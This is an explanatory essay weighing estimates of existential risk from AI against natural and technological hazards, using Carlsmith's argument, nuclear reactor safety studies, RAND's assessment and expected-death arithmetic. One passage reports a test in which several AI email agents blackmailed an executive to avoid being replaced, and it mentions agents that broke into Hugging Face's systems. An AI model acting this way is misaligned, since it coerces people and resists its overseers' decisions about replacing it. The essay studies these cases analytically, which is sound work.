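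Thorstad replies that an agent could avoid shutdown without coming close to disempowering humanity, and that counting states would also imply that the danger is easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with a large sealed network of harmless states, in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would choose to enter the network and stay there. If a clever agent would see that all those states are much alike, then we can't predict much about its behavior from the number of states. Thorstad also argues that training doesn't assign goals at random, and that having more harmful options doesn't in itself make an agent more dangerous, just as a man who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her is no more dangerous because he could commit many other crimes against her.

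These are good objections to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. They are weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only *some* deployed systems to seek power, not most. One in a thousand could be enough if companies deploy many thousands. The other 999 might help people stop it, though, which would be a reason to lower the probability of disempowerment.

The test with GPT-4o shows that a model can recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it. Carlsmith points out that a system programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Thorstad himself says that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to hide it.

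Showing that an argument fails also doesn't show that its conclusion is improbable. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that anyone has established a figure as high as 40% for alignment difficulty. Justifying a figure of 0.1% instead would take positive evidence that safe systems are easy to build, or that dangerous ones won't look attractive to deploy.

### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports

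*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that are easier to test, including whether AI systems develop the wrong goals and whether they seek power to achieve them. Researchers have since collected much more evidence, most of it about what AI can do.

The clearest trend is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by the time they take a skilled person. METR reported in 2025 that the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth has been faster since 2024. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time roughly doubled in the spring of 2026. This supports the possibility premise, since Carlsmith's systems must be able to plan and carry out long tasks. Companies already sell AI agents, which supports the incentives premise.

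Tests suggest that AI models are also getting better at hacking, one of the abilities that could give an AI system power over people. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

Someone convinced by all this could raise both possibility and incentives to 100%. Leaving Carlsmith's other numbers alone, the total becomes

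0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Evidence that powerful AI is coming can therefore at most double his original estimate, unless it also changes the probability of the later premises. It might make them more or less likely. Faster progress leaves less time to learn from failures, but a model that finds software flaws can also help defenders repair them.

A dangerous AI capability causes losses only when there is also a motive or a mistake, access to something valuable, and defences that fail. By July 2026, for instance, insurers had still not seen many of the mass claims they feared from AI-assisted hacking.

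Some separate evidence suggests that alignment is difficult. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models as email agents at invented companies. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in most runs. This tests Thorstad's point better than a question to GPT-4o does, because the models had a chance to act. But Anthropic designed the situation to give them few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being tested, but they broke into real systems.

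These findings show that current training doesn't reliably keep models within their instructions. They don't establish Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are *much harder* to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. It is also unclear whether the models were pursuing power, either for its own sake or as a means to some larger goal. The cases give some support to Goertzel, since people noticed the bad behaviour while the systems were still fairly weak, but that support is limited because nobody can count the deceptions that succeeded.

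The later premises have barely been tested. The most expensive device failures on record caused perhaps $20 billion in losses, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's threshold for power-seeking, and none involved AI. No AI system has disempowered even a small country, so researchers have no smaller case of disempowerment to study. No experiment could settle whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, because that depends partly on what makes a future good.

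### Steps that leave physical traces

Estimates of the risk from natural catastrophes also multiply the probabilities of several steps, and some of those probabilities are guesses too. But the physical record limits how high the estimates can go. Even if every super-eruption were an existential catastrophe, the risk could not exceed the rate of super-eruptions, which ash deposits suggest is about 0.6% per century. Telescope surveys and craters limit estimates of the risk from asteroids in the same way.

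No observation sets a similar upper limit on the risk from AI. Someone who accepts that powerful AI is coming can give the remaining steps a probability of almost zero or almost 100% without contradicting any record, as Carlsmith's reviewers nearly did. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival limit the plausible risk of natural extinction but not the risk from AI, because people have never faced an AI system more capable than themselves.

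## Assessments that set technological and natural hazards side by side

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers faced much the same problem as people who estimate the risk from AI today. They could not estimate the risk by counting past disasters, because none of the roughly 50 commercial reactors in the United States had ever released a large amount of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) instead calculated the risk from possible failures and compared it with the risk from earthquakes, hurricanes and meteorites. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which took 60 people three years.

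The study plotted how often different hazards could be expected to exceed given levels of deaths and property damage. The curve for 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, was far below those for earthquakes and hurricanes and close to the one for meteorites. According to the study, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people, and about 1,000 times more likely to cause very expensive damage. It estimated a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 2.5 million for a hurricane.

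The study's curves for deaths included only people who would die soon after an accident, on the grounds that records of other disasters also lacked later deaths. But radiation can cause cancers that appear years afterwards, so this choice probably made reactors look less deadly, much as leaving out heat deaths does for natural disasters. The study estimated these cancers separately and predicted that they would be hard to detect among cancers from other causes.

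The study's stated uncertainties were also surprisingly small. The probabilities of reactor accidents might be five times higher or lower than shown, and those of the largest natural disasters on record might be five times higher or 20 times lower. The stated uncertainty was therefore no larger for accidents that had never happened than for the worst recorded disasters.

### The Lewis review

After a congressman complained about the study, the commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

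They blamed a shortage of data, poor statistics and the study's treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a fire destroys both, the chance of losing both pumps is about 100 times higher. An analyst who isn't sure how likely the fire is should give a very wide range for that chance.

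Other errors led the study to overstate the risk. It gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, for instance, and often borrowed cautious assumptions from the regulators. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which set of errors was larger.

They also doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes and fires add almost nothing to the risk of a reactor accident. The graph compared earthquakes with nuclear accidents as separate hazards, but an earthquake could also cause a nuclear accident. In 2011, the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

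Reactors had not been running long enough to check the study's estimate that the chance of a core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors of the kind it examined had run for a total of about 200 years without a core melt, but they would have had a 6% chance of doing so even if the true annual chance had been one in 70. The record alone could therefore rule out only rates nearly 300 times the study's estimate or more. The case for a lower rate depended on fault trees, and one of the reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that this method could give high confidence in a figure so far below the limit set by experience. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

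The commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the review's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary, which contained the graphs, and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Staff who used the study's curves to compare reactors with other hazards now had to state how uncertain the curves were.

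None of this showed that reactors were more dangerous than hurricanes. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. But even an uncertainty factor of 65 instead of five would not reverse the ranking when the gap was a factor of 10,000, at least for early deaths.

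Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was paying too little attention to both. The study was more useful for identifying how reactors might fail than for estimating how often they would, and the same may be true of fault trees for AI.

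### The asteroid test

The Reactor Safety Study did not judge whether the risk it calculated was acceptable. Some physicists have suggested that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than a natural one. They discussed this rule around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei in a new machine. A few people feared the collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

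Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. Because the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars don't keep disappearing, the groups could set upper limits on the danger. One group's main limit was a chance of two in 100 million over the machine's planned ten years, and the group described this risk as safe.

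Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The other group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero.

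The "asteroid test" offered a way to defend such limits. Kent calls a large asteroid impact the greatest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might have only a one in ten chance of killing everyone. That puts the risk of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. An artificial risk passes the test if it is below about one in a billion per year or, in a stricter version, far below that. The main limit for the collider is two in a billion per year, which narrowly fails even the looser version.

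Kent objects that one risk doesn't justify another. Everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The test also depends on the asteroid risk being either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate, when scientists are already looking for ways to deflect asteroids. Kent doesn't dismiss the test, which he accepts many thoughtful people find reasonable, but he says there are serious arguments against it and nobody can use it to justify a risk of catastrophe until there is much wider agreement.

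Kent prefers to compare catastrophe risks with existing safety rules. British guidelines on nuclear waste didn't accept an annual risk above one in a million of killing a handful of people. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, a million times stricter than the asteroid test. Counting future generations lowers the limit to one in 10²². Kent admits that people may call such limits utopian, and that the limits leave out the benefits of an experiment.

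Scientists have sometimes used much looser limits. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could find no calculation that would give this figure. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the figure up.

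Almost any published estimate of the extinction risk from AI would fail the asteroid test. Ord's one in ten per century averages one in 1,000 per year, a million times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.4% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 per year, or 50,000 times the limit. Even Thorstad's 0.00002% by 2070, the lowest of the reviewers' totals for Carlsmith's argument, is about four times the limit. Ord's and Thorstad's figures also include catastrophes that leave survivors. Because these estimates all fail the test despite differing by a factor of 250,000, the test isn't much help in deciding what to do about AI.

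The result also depends on using asteroids as the benchmark. Ord's estimate for all natural risks other than pandemics, about one in a million per year, is 1,000 times higher than the limit in the asteroid test. Thorstad's estimate of AI risk would easily pass a test based on that higher figure, but Ord's and the superforecasters' would still fail. If Kent is right, though, the risk from AI would not be acceptable just because it was lower than the risk from nature.

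### How much evidence to demand

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks how strong the evidence for a technological catastrophe has to be before people should take it seriously. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing.

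Price points out that institutions already set their standards of proof by how serious a mistake would be. Emergency rooms investigate many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. For a risk of extinction, wrongly ignoring the danger is the worse mistake, so he thinks people who want to set it aside have more to prove.

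Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, but the engineers thought the actual chance was closer to one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a benchmark from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk.

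Price's benchmark is imprecise because it is a risk per flight, and he doesn't say what would count as a flight for AI. If he means a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 800 deaths, which Kent would consider far too many. But the exact figure hardly affects Price's argument, since most published estimates of the risk from AI are well above it.

One objection is that anyone could demand attention by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. Price agrees that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says that leading AI scientists give estimates that are "very far from tiny". This reply depends on how much weight those estimates deserve, and Narayanan and Kapoor would give them very little. Price accepts that the probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but thinks decision-makers have to use them anyway.

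Price makes a good case for investigating the risk from AI, and the American search for asteroids follows the same principle. But a low threshold for taking a risk seriously doesn't strengthen the evidence for it, so someone could accept everything Price says and still think AI is less dangerous than a super-eruption.

### Four catastrophes in one review

Noy and Uher (2022), two economists at Victoria University of Wellington, reviewed research on solar storms, super-eruptions, pandemics and AI in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*. They concluded that AI most likely poses the highest global catastrophic and existential risk of the four.

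Noy and Uher cite three sources for that ranking: Ord's estimate of one in ten, work by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant in that survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Noy and Uher also cite two surveys of AI experts, mainly about when AI might match or exceed human abilities. In one of these, the experts gave a one in three chance that superintelligent AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

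The ranking is based on judgement, and the sources aren't fully independent. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the same Oxford institute, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most. Noy and Uher didn't produce a new estimate, so citing their ranking alongside Ord's would partly count his opinion twice.

Even the 2008 survey ranked AI below engineered pandemics on one measure, the chance of killing more than a billion people by 2100. Its participants put that chance at 10% for engineered pandemics and 5% for AI. They put the chance of extinction by then higher for AI, at 5%, than for engineered pandemics, at 2%. They gave natural pandemics the same 5% chance as AI of killing more than a billion people, but only a 0.05% chance of causing extinction.

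The review covers the cost of the natural hazards in much more detail. One study it cites estimates that a solar storm somewhat weaker than the Carrington event would cost the world economy up to $3.4 trillion in the first year if the power stayed off for a year. Lloyd's estimates a similar loss over five years in its scenario of an attack on payment systems. If such a storm has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is up to $34 billion a year. Other researchers doubt that the storm would destroy much equipment, and expect only short power cuts and modest losses.

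For AI, Noy and Uher found no estimates of specific social or economic damage, so they could only describe how a catastrophe might happen and report how likely experts thought one was. Their review therefore provides no evidence about yearly financial losses, and its evidence about extinction is only as strong as the expert opinions it collects.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide, a looser standard than one requiring the death of a tenth of humanity. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke quotes a definition that also includes threats that could destroy critical infrastructure. An extreme version of the shutdown Gangu described might qualify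 even if it killed few people directly.

In 2024, the policy research organisation RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which estimates likelihood where possible and describes how each risk might change over the next decade.

| Threat | Direction of risk | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rising, by an unknown amount | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
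| Nuclear war | Rising | Negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | Rising | No single figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents |
| Climate change | Rising | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
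| Asteroids and comets | Steady or falling | Once in about 10 million years for a 3 km object | Geological record and telescope surveys |
| Super-eruptions | Steady or falling | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, limited for their global effects |

The table gives some support to the idea that technological risks will overtake natural ones, because the risks from asteroids and eruptions are steady or falling while the risk from AI appears to be rising. But RAND says the uncertainty about AI is too great to judge the size of the change with any confidence. Nobody can tell from the table whether the risk from AI already exceeds the risk from eruptions, or when it will, because the current level of AI risk and its rate of growth are unknown.

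RAND explains its approach in a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Specialists call a risk "deeply uncertain" when they can't agree on how to model it or what probabilities to use. RAND applies the phrase to AI, where the chance of catastrophe depends partly on what people decide about safety. Estimates for nuclear war run from almost nothing to more than 80%, and leaders can change the risk quickly. Averaging such estimates would produce a number that looks precise but is of little use to a government. RAND can give a rate for eruptions because no human decision affects how often they happen.

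RAND's main chart shows how far the consequences would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than plotting probability against damage as the Reactor Safety Study did. This avoids the mistake Lewis and colleagues found in that study, of making an uncertain number look reliable. But a reader can't use the chart to tell which risk is bigger or to decide how to divide a budget between AI and volcanoes.

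The options for reducing the risks also differ. RAND knows of no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, but governments can plan warnings, evacuations and food supplies. RAND lists several possible ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including pausing development until safety protocols exist, but it marks response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take.

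The six threats also overlap. RAND says AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and its pandemic category already includes engineered diseases. *Extinction of the human species* describes three routes from AI to catastrophe. One is a loss of control over AI itself, and the other two are more powerful warfare and faster progress in fields such as biology. As with the Delphi panel's 24 risks, an analyst who added up the threats could count the same deaths twice.

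### National risk registers

Governments also publish rankings for everyday emergency planning, and AI is much less prominent in them. Britain's National Risk Register rates a reasonable worst case for each hazard on five levels of likelihood and five of impact. It estimates likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. The 2023 edition gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance and rates its impact "catastrophic", the highest level.

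AI has no square of its own on the grid. The 2023 edition describes it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy or society, rather than an acute risk, meaning a sudden emergency. The 2025 edition again limits its grid to acute risks. These include cyberattacks on infrastructure, which AI might help someone carry out.

The grid would show little about extreme risks even if it included AI. Its lowest likelihood level covers everything below 0.2%. The chance of a super-eruption somewhere in the world in five years is about 0.03%, and the superforecasters' latest figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.1%. Both would be in the lowest level, along with events a thousand times less likely. The highest impact level has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills several thousand people in Britain would get the same impact rating as one that kills everybody.

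Switzerland's national risk analysis of 2020 uses a more detailed scale. For most of its 44 hazards, experts estimate how often a serious event would occur, such as once in 50 years, and convert deaths, damage and other harm into Swiss francs. For deliberate attacks, they estimate plausibility instead of frequency. A long electricity shortage and a pandemic rank among the greatest risks. The analysis has separate scenarios for a cyberattack and a data centre failure but none for AI, so losses from an AI-caused cyberattack or data centre failure would count under those scenarios.

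## How the result changes with the measure, the period and the worst cases

Official assessments rarely multiply the chance of extinction from AI by the number of people who would die, although the calculation is short. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI has a probability p of killing all of them within a century, the expected number of deaths per year is

p × 8.2 billion / 100 = p × 82 million

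Munich Re counted an average of 17,800 deaths a year from natural disasters over the past ten years. Expected deaths from AI would match that average if p were 17,800 / 82 million, or 0.022% per century (about one in 4,600). They would match the thirty-year average of 41,900 deaths a year if p were 0.051%.

The persuasion tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 were made in 2022, so they cover about 78 years and need converting for use in this formula. If the yearly risk is constant, a chance q over 78 years becomes 1 − (1 − q)^(100/78) over a century. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave a mean probability of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

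| Estimate for AI | Chance per century | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.51% | 420,000 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 3.8% | 3.1 million |
| Metaculus, 2026 | about 4% | 3.3 million |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | up to 8.2 million |

Ord's figure is a maximum because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors.

Even the lowest figure in the table is 24 times Munich Re's recent average for deaths from natural disasters. But Thorstad's estimate of the existential risk from AI, 0.00002% by 2070, implies at most 33 deaths a year, about the yearly average from four large device failures combined since 2017. Expected deaths from AI therefore range from 33 to 8.2 million a year, and whether AI ranks above or below natural disasters depends almost entirely on whose probability we use.

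No record can show whether Ord or the superforecasters are right. If Ord's figure is correct and the risk is constant, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten years. If the superforecasters are correct, the chance is 99.95%. Ten more years of survival would therefore be almost no evidence for either estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts generally comes slowly, and that it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the distant outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed either side's views, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

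Some people doubt that a 0.022% chance of extinction is equivalent to 17,800 deaths a year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the expected number of deaths as a minimum measure of how bad such a risk is. Risk-averse people would consider the small chance of extinction worse than the regular deaths, while others would consider them equally bad. Someone who thinks we should ignore very small probabilities would reject this minimum.

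### Adding rare natural catastrophes

Munich Re's averages don't include a super-eruption, because none has happened since its records began. Suppose one happens every 17,000 years, in line with one estimate from the geological record, and kills a tenth of humanity. The death toll is an assumption. Super-eruptions then add

820 million / 17,000 ≈ 48,000 deaths a year

to the natural side, nearly three times the ten-year average for all the disasters that Munich Re counts. Natural pandemics would add even more. The superforecasters gave them a 1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which comes to at least 105,000 deaths a year.

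| What counts as a natural disaster | Deaths a year | Break-even chance of AI extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's ten-year average | 17,800 | 0.022% |
| Munich Re's thirty-year average | 41,900 | 0.051% |
| Ten-year average plus super-eruptions | 66,000 | 0.081% |
| The same plus natural pandemics | 171,000 | 0.21% |
| Heat deaths alone | 489,000 | 0.60% |

The threshold rises by a factor of 27 from the top of the table to the bottom. The domain experts' 3.8% is above the threshold in every row, so on their forecast AI is deadlier than natural disasters however we count them. The superforecasters' 0.51% is above every threshold except the one for heat. Their forecast would exceed that threshold too if we included AI catastrophes that leave survivors. Their medians imply a chance of about 1.7% that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, but not everyone, by 2100. This adds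 at least 180,000 deaths a year and brings the total to 600,000.

The eruption figure depends heavily on the assumed death toll. If only one super-eruption in ten killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold without pandemics would be 0.028% instead of 0.081%. If every one killed half of humanity, it would be 0.32%. The threshold would exceed the superforecasters' 0.51% only if we assumed that every super-eruption kills nearly everyone, but humans have survived at least four.

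### When the analysis itself is wrong

A sceptic might try to show that the chance of extinction from AI is well below 0.022%. The difficulty is that a very small probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

An analyst who reports a probability has calculated P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if her reasoning is correct. We want P(X), which also includes the chance of catastrophe if she has made a mistake.

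In one example, a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This accounts for nearly all of the overall probability, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the reported figure.

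The chance that a paper has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff miscalculate drug doses about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on getting them right.

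The underlying theory can also be wrong or misapplied. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Small chances of error add up in the argument that the risk from the Brookhaven collider is at most two in a billion per year. The argument has around 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.3%, more than a million times the limit itself. The original argument ignored the anthropic shadow, the bias from looking only at a survivor's past, and the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this. The corrected limit was lower than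 the original, so the mistake was harmless.

Some estimates are so small that only the chance of error matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that such a number lacks robustness because the chance that it is wrong is so much larger.

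The same problem affects attempts to show that AI is safer than natural disasters. Suppose an analyst concludes that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million per century, or 82 expected deaths a year. She gives a 5% chance that her argument is unsound, in which case she would accept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.51%. Her overall probability is then 0.026%, or about 21,000 deaths a year, which is above the break-even point. To stay below that point, she has to be about 96% sure of her argument.

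High estimates are much less sensitive to error. If Ord's 10% estimate also had a 5% chance of resting on a mistake, and he too would accept 0.51% in that case, his estimate would fall only to 9.5%.

Low estimates of natural extinction risk can also be wrong, but several partly independent arguments support them, including humanity's long survival and the lifespans of related species. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has a comparable set of independent arguments that the risk from AI is very low.

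Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other figure is higher. With ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily go either way. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should be taken at face value, the overall probability in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

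The weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of X if the analysis is wrong, because nobody knows how dangerous something is when the best analysis of it is wrong. If the analyst set this value at 10% instead of 0.51%, her overall probability would be 0.5%. If she set it at 0.01%, the possibility of error would hardly affect the comparison with natural disasters. The formula shows how much certainty a low estimate requires, but this value is still a matter of judgement, and a worried person and a sceptic will choose different ones.

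### Heavy tails

Natural disaster losses have a heavy tail of rare, very large events. Analysts often describe this tail with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). The smaller α is, the more common very large losses are.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a disaster that kills 1,000 people happens once a year on average, and that larger ones kill 10,000, 100,000 and so on, up to a billion. If each size is ten times rarer than the one below it (α = 1), each of the seven sizes adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, for a total of 7,000. The table shows how the total changes if the larger disasters are more or less rare. The middle column gives the yearly average from a record long enough to include the three smallest sizes at their usual frequency, but with none of the larger ones.

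| Each tenfold larger disaster is | Average in the record | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer (α = 1.3) | 1,750 | 1,980 |
| 10 times rarer (α = 1) | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 times rarer (α = 0.7) | 7,000 | 127,000 |

The record gives a fairly good estimate in the first row but misses about 94% of the expected deaths in the last, because there each step up in size adds twice as many deaths a year as the step before. When α is 1 or less, the average is finite only because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive.

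We often can't tell from a few decades of data which row we are in, because the rows differ most in events that haven't happened yet. The result also depends on which probability distribution researchers assume. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, note that researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks but an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Very large events are much rarer under an exponential distribution. In both cases, the researchers had not seen the extreme events they were trying to predict.

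Beard, Rowe and Fox describe an argument by Gordon Woo that analysts should count near misses along with actual disasters. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact, but those records may well include several close passes. Near misses are harder to use for AI because nobody can say how close the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came to a catastrophe, whereas astronomers can measure how far away an asteroid passed.

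The worst cases account for almost all the expected deaths from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050. If that disaster killed 50 people, the survey's threshold, this chance would add little more than one expected death a year. The experts also gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe over the same period, which adds at least 670,000 a year. Even a complete and accurate record of small AI accidents would therefore be of little use for estimating expected deaths.

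### Risks that persist and risks that pass

All these yearly averages rest on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time, which is reasonable for natural hazards. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, follows Bostrom in calling these hazards state risks, because they last as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable state. The chance of a large asteroid impact is about the same every year, so the total risk grows with time.

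AI may instead pose a step risk, which is concentrated in a transition such as the arrival of AI far more capable than humans. McAleese expects the risk to stop growing if humanity gets through the transition safely, and a well-designed AI might then reduce other dangers.

Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 4% this century and all of it falls within a ten-year transition to advanced AI. The average over the century is 3.3 million expected deaths a year, but the expected toll would be about 33 million a year during the transition and zero in the other ninety years. Twenty years without a catastrophe before the transition would not be evidence that AI is safe, and a government that spread its precautions evenly over the century would spend 90% of its budget in years with no risk. The average is more useful to someone who has no idea when the transition will come, because it reflects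 that uncertainty.

The experts' 2026 forecasts for rapid AI progress imply that the risk of catastrophe is higher in the next few decades, at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting medians. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to look for a similar "time of perils" in biology, a period when new technology raises the danger.

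The ranking can also reverse over a long enough period. At Ord's rate of one in 10,000 per century, the natural risk of existential catastrophe adds up to 0.4% in about 4,000 years. After that, it would exceed the risk from AI if the superforecasters' 0.4% were the entire risk from a single AI transition. Exceeding Ord's own 10% estimate for AI would take over 100,000 years. Both calculations assume that people never get better at deflecting asteroids or surviving eruptions, which seems unlikely over such long periods.

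The distinction also matters because companies and governments could postpone a more capable AI, whereas nobody can postpone an eruption. McAleese guesses that each extra year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. A year's delay would also expose humanity to another year of natural risk, but at Ord's rate this adds only 0.0001 percentage points. If AI and nature were the only dangers, the delay would reduce the total risk even if McAleese's guess were a thousand times too high. But McAleese points out that there are other dangers. If advanced AI would protect people from engineered diseases, for example, a delay would prolong that danger too.

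### Harm that builds up slowly

Multiplying a probability by a death toll works best for a single event with a date. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such an event a decisive catastrophe and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The smaller harms, none of which would be an existential catastrophe alone, include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.

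The accumulative type is hard to include on either side of the comparison. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a decisive event, and survey respondents who have a sudden takeover in mind may leave out gradual collapse. Loss records can also miss gradual harm, because they mostly list incidents. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI raised that number by 0.03%, perhaps through bad medical advice or worse mental health, it would kill as many people as the natural disasters that Munich Re counts, but incident databases would probably miss it. Epidemiologists might detect the effect by comparing death rates, as they do for heat.

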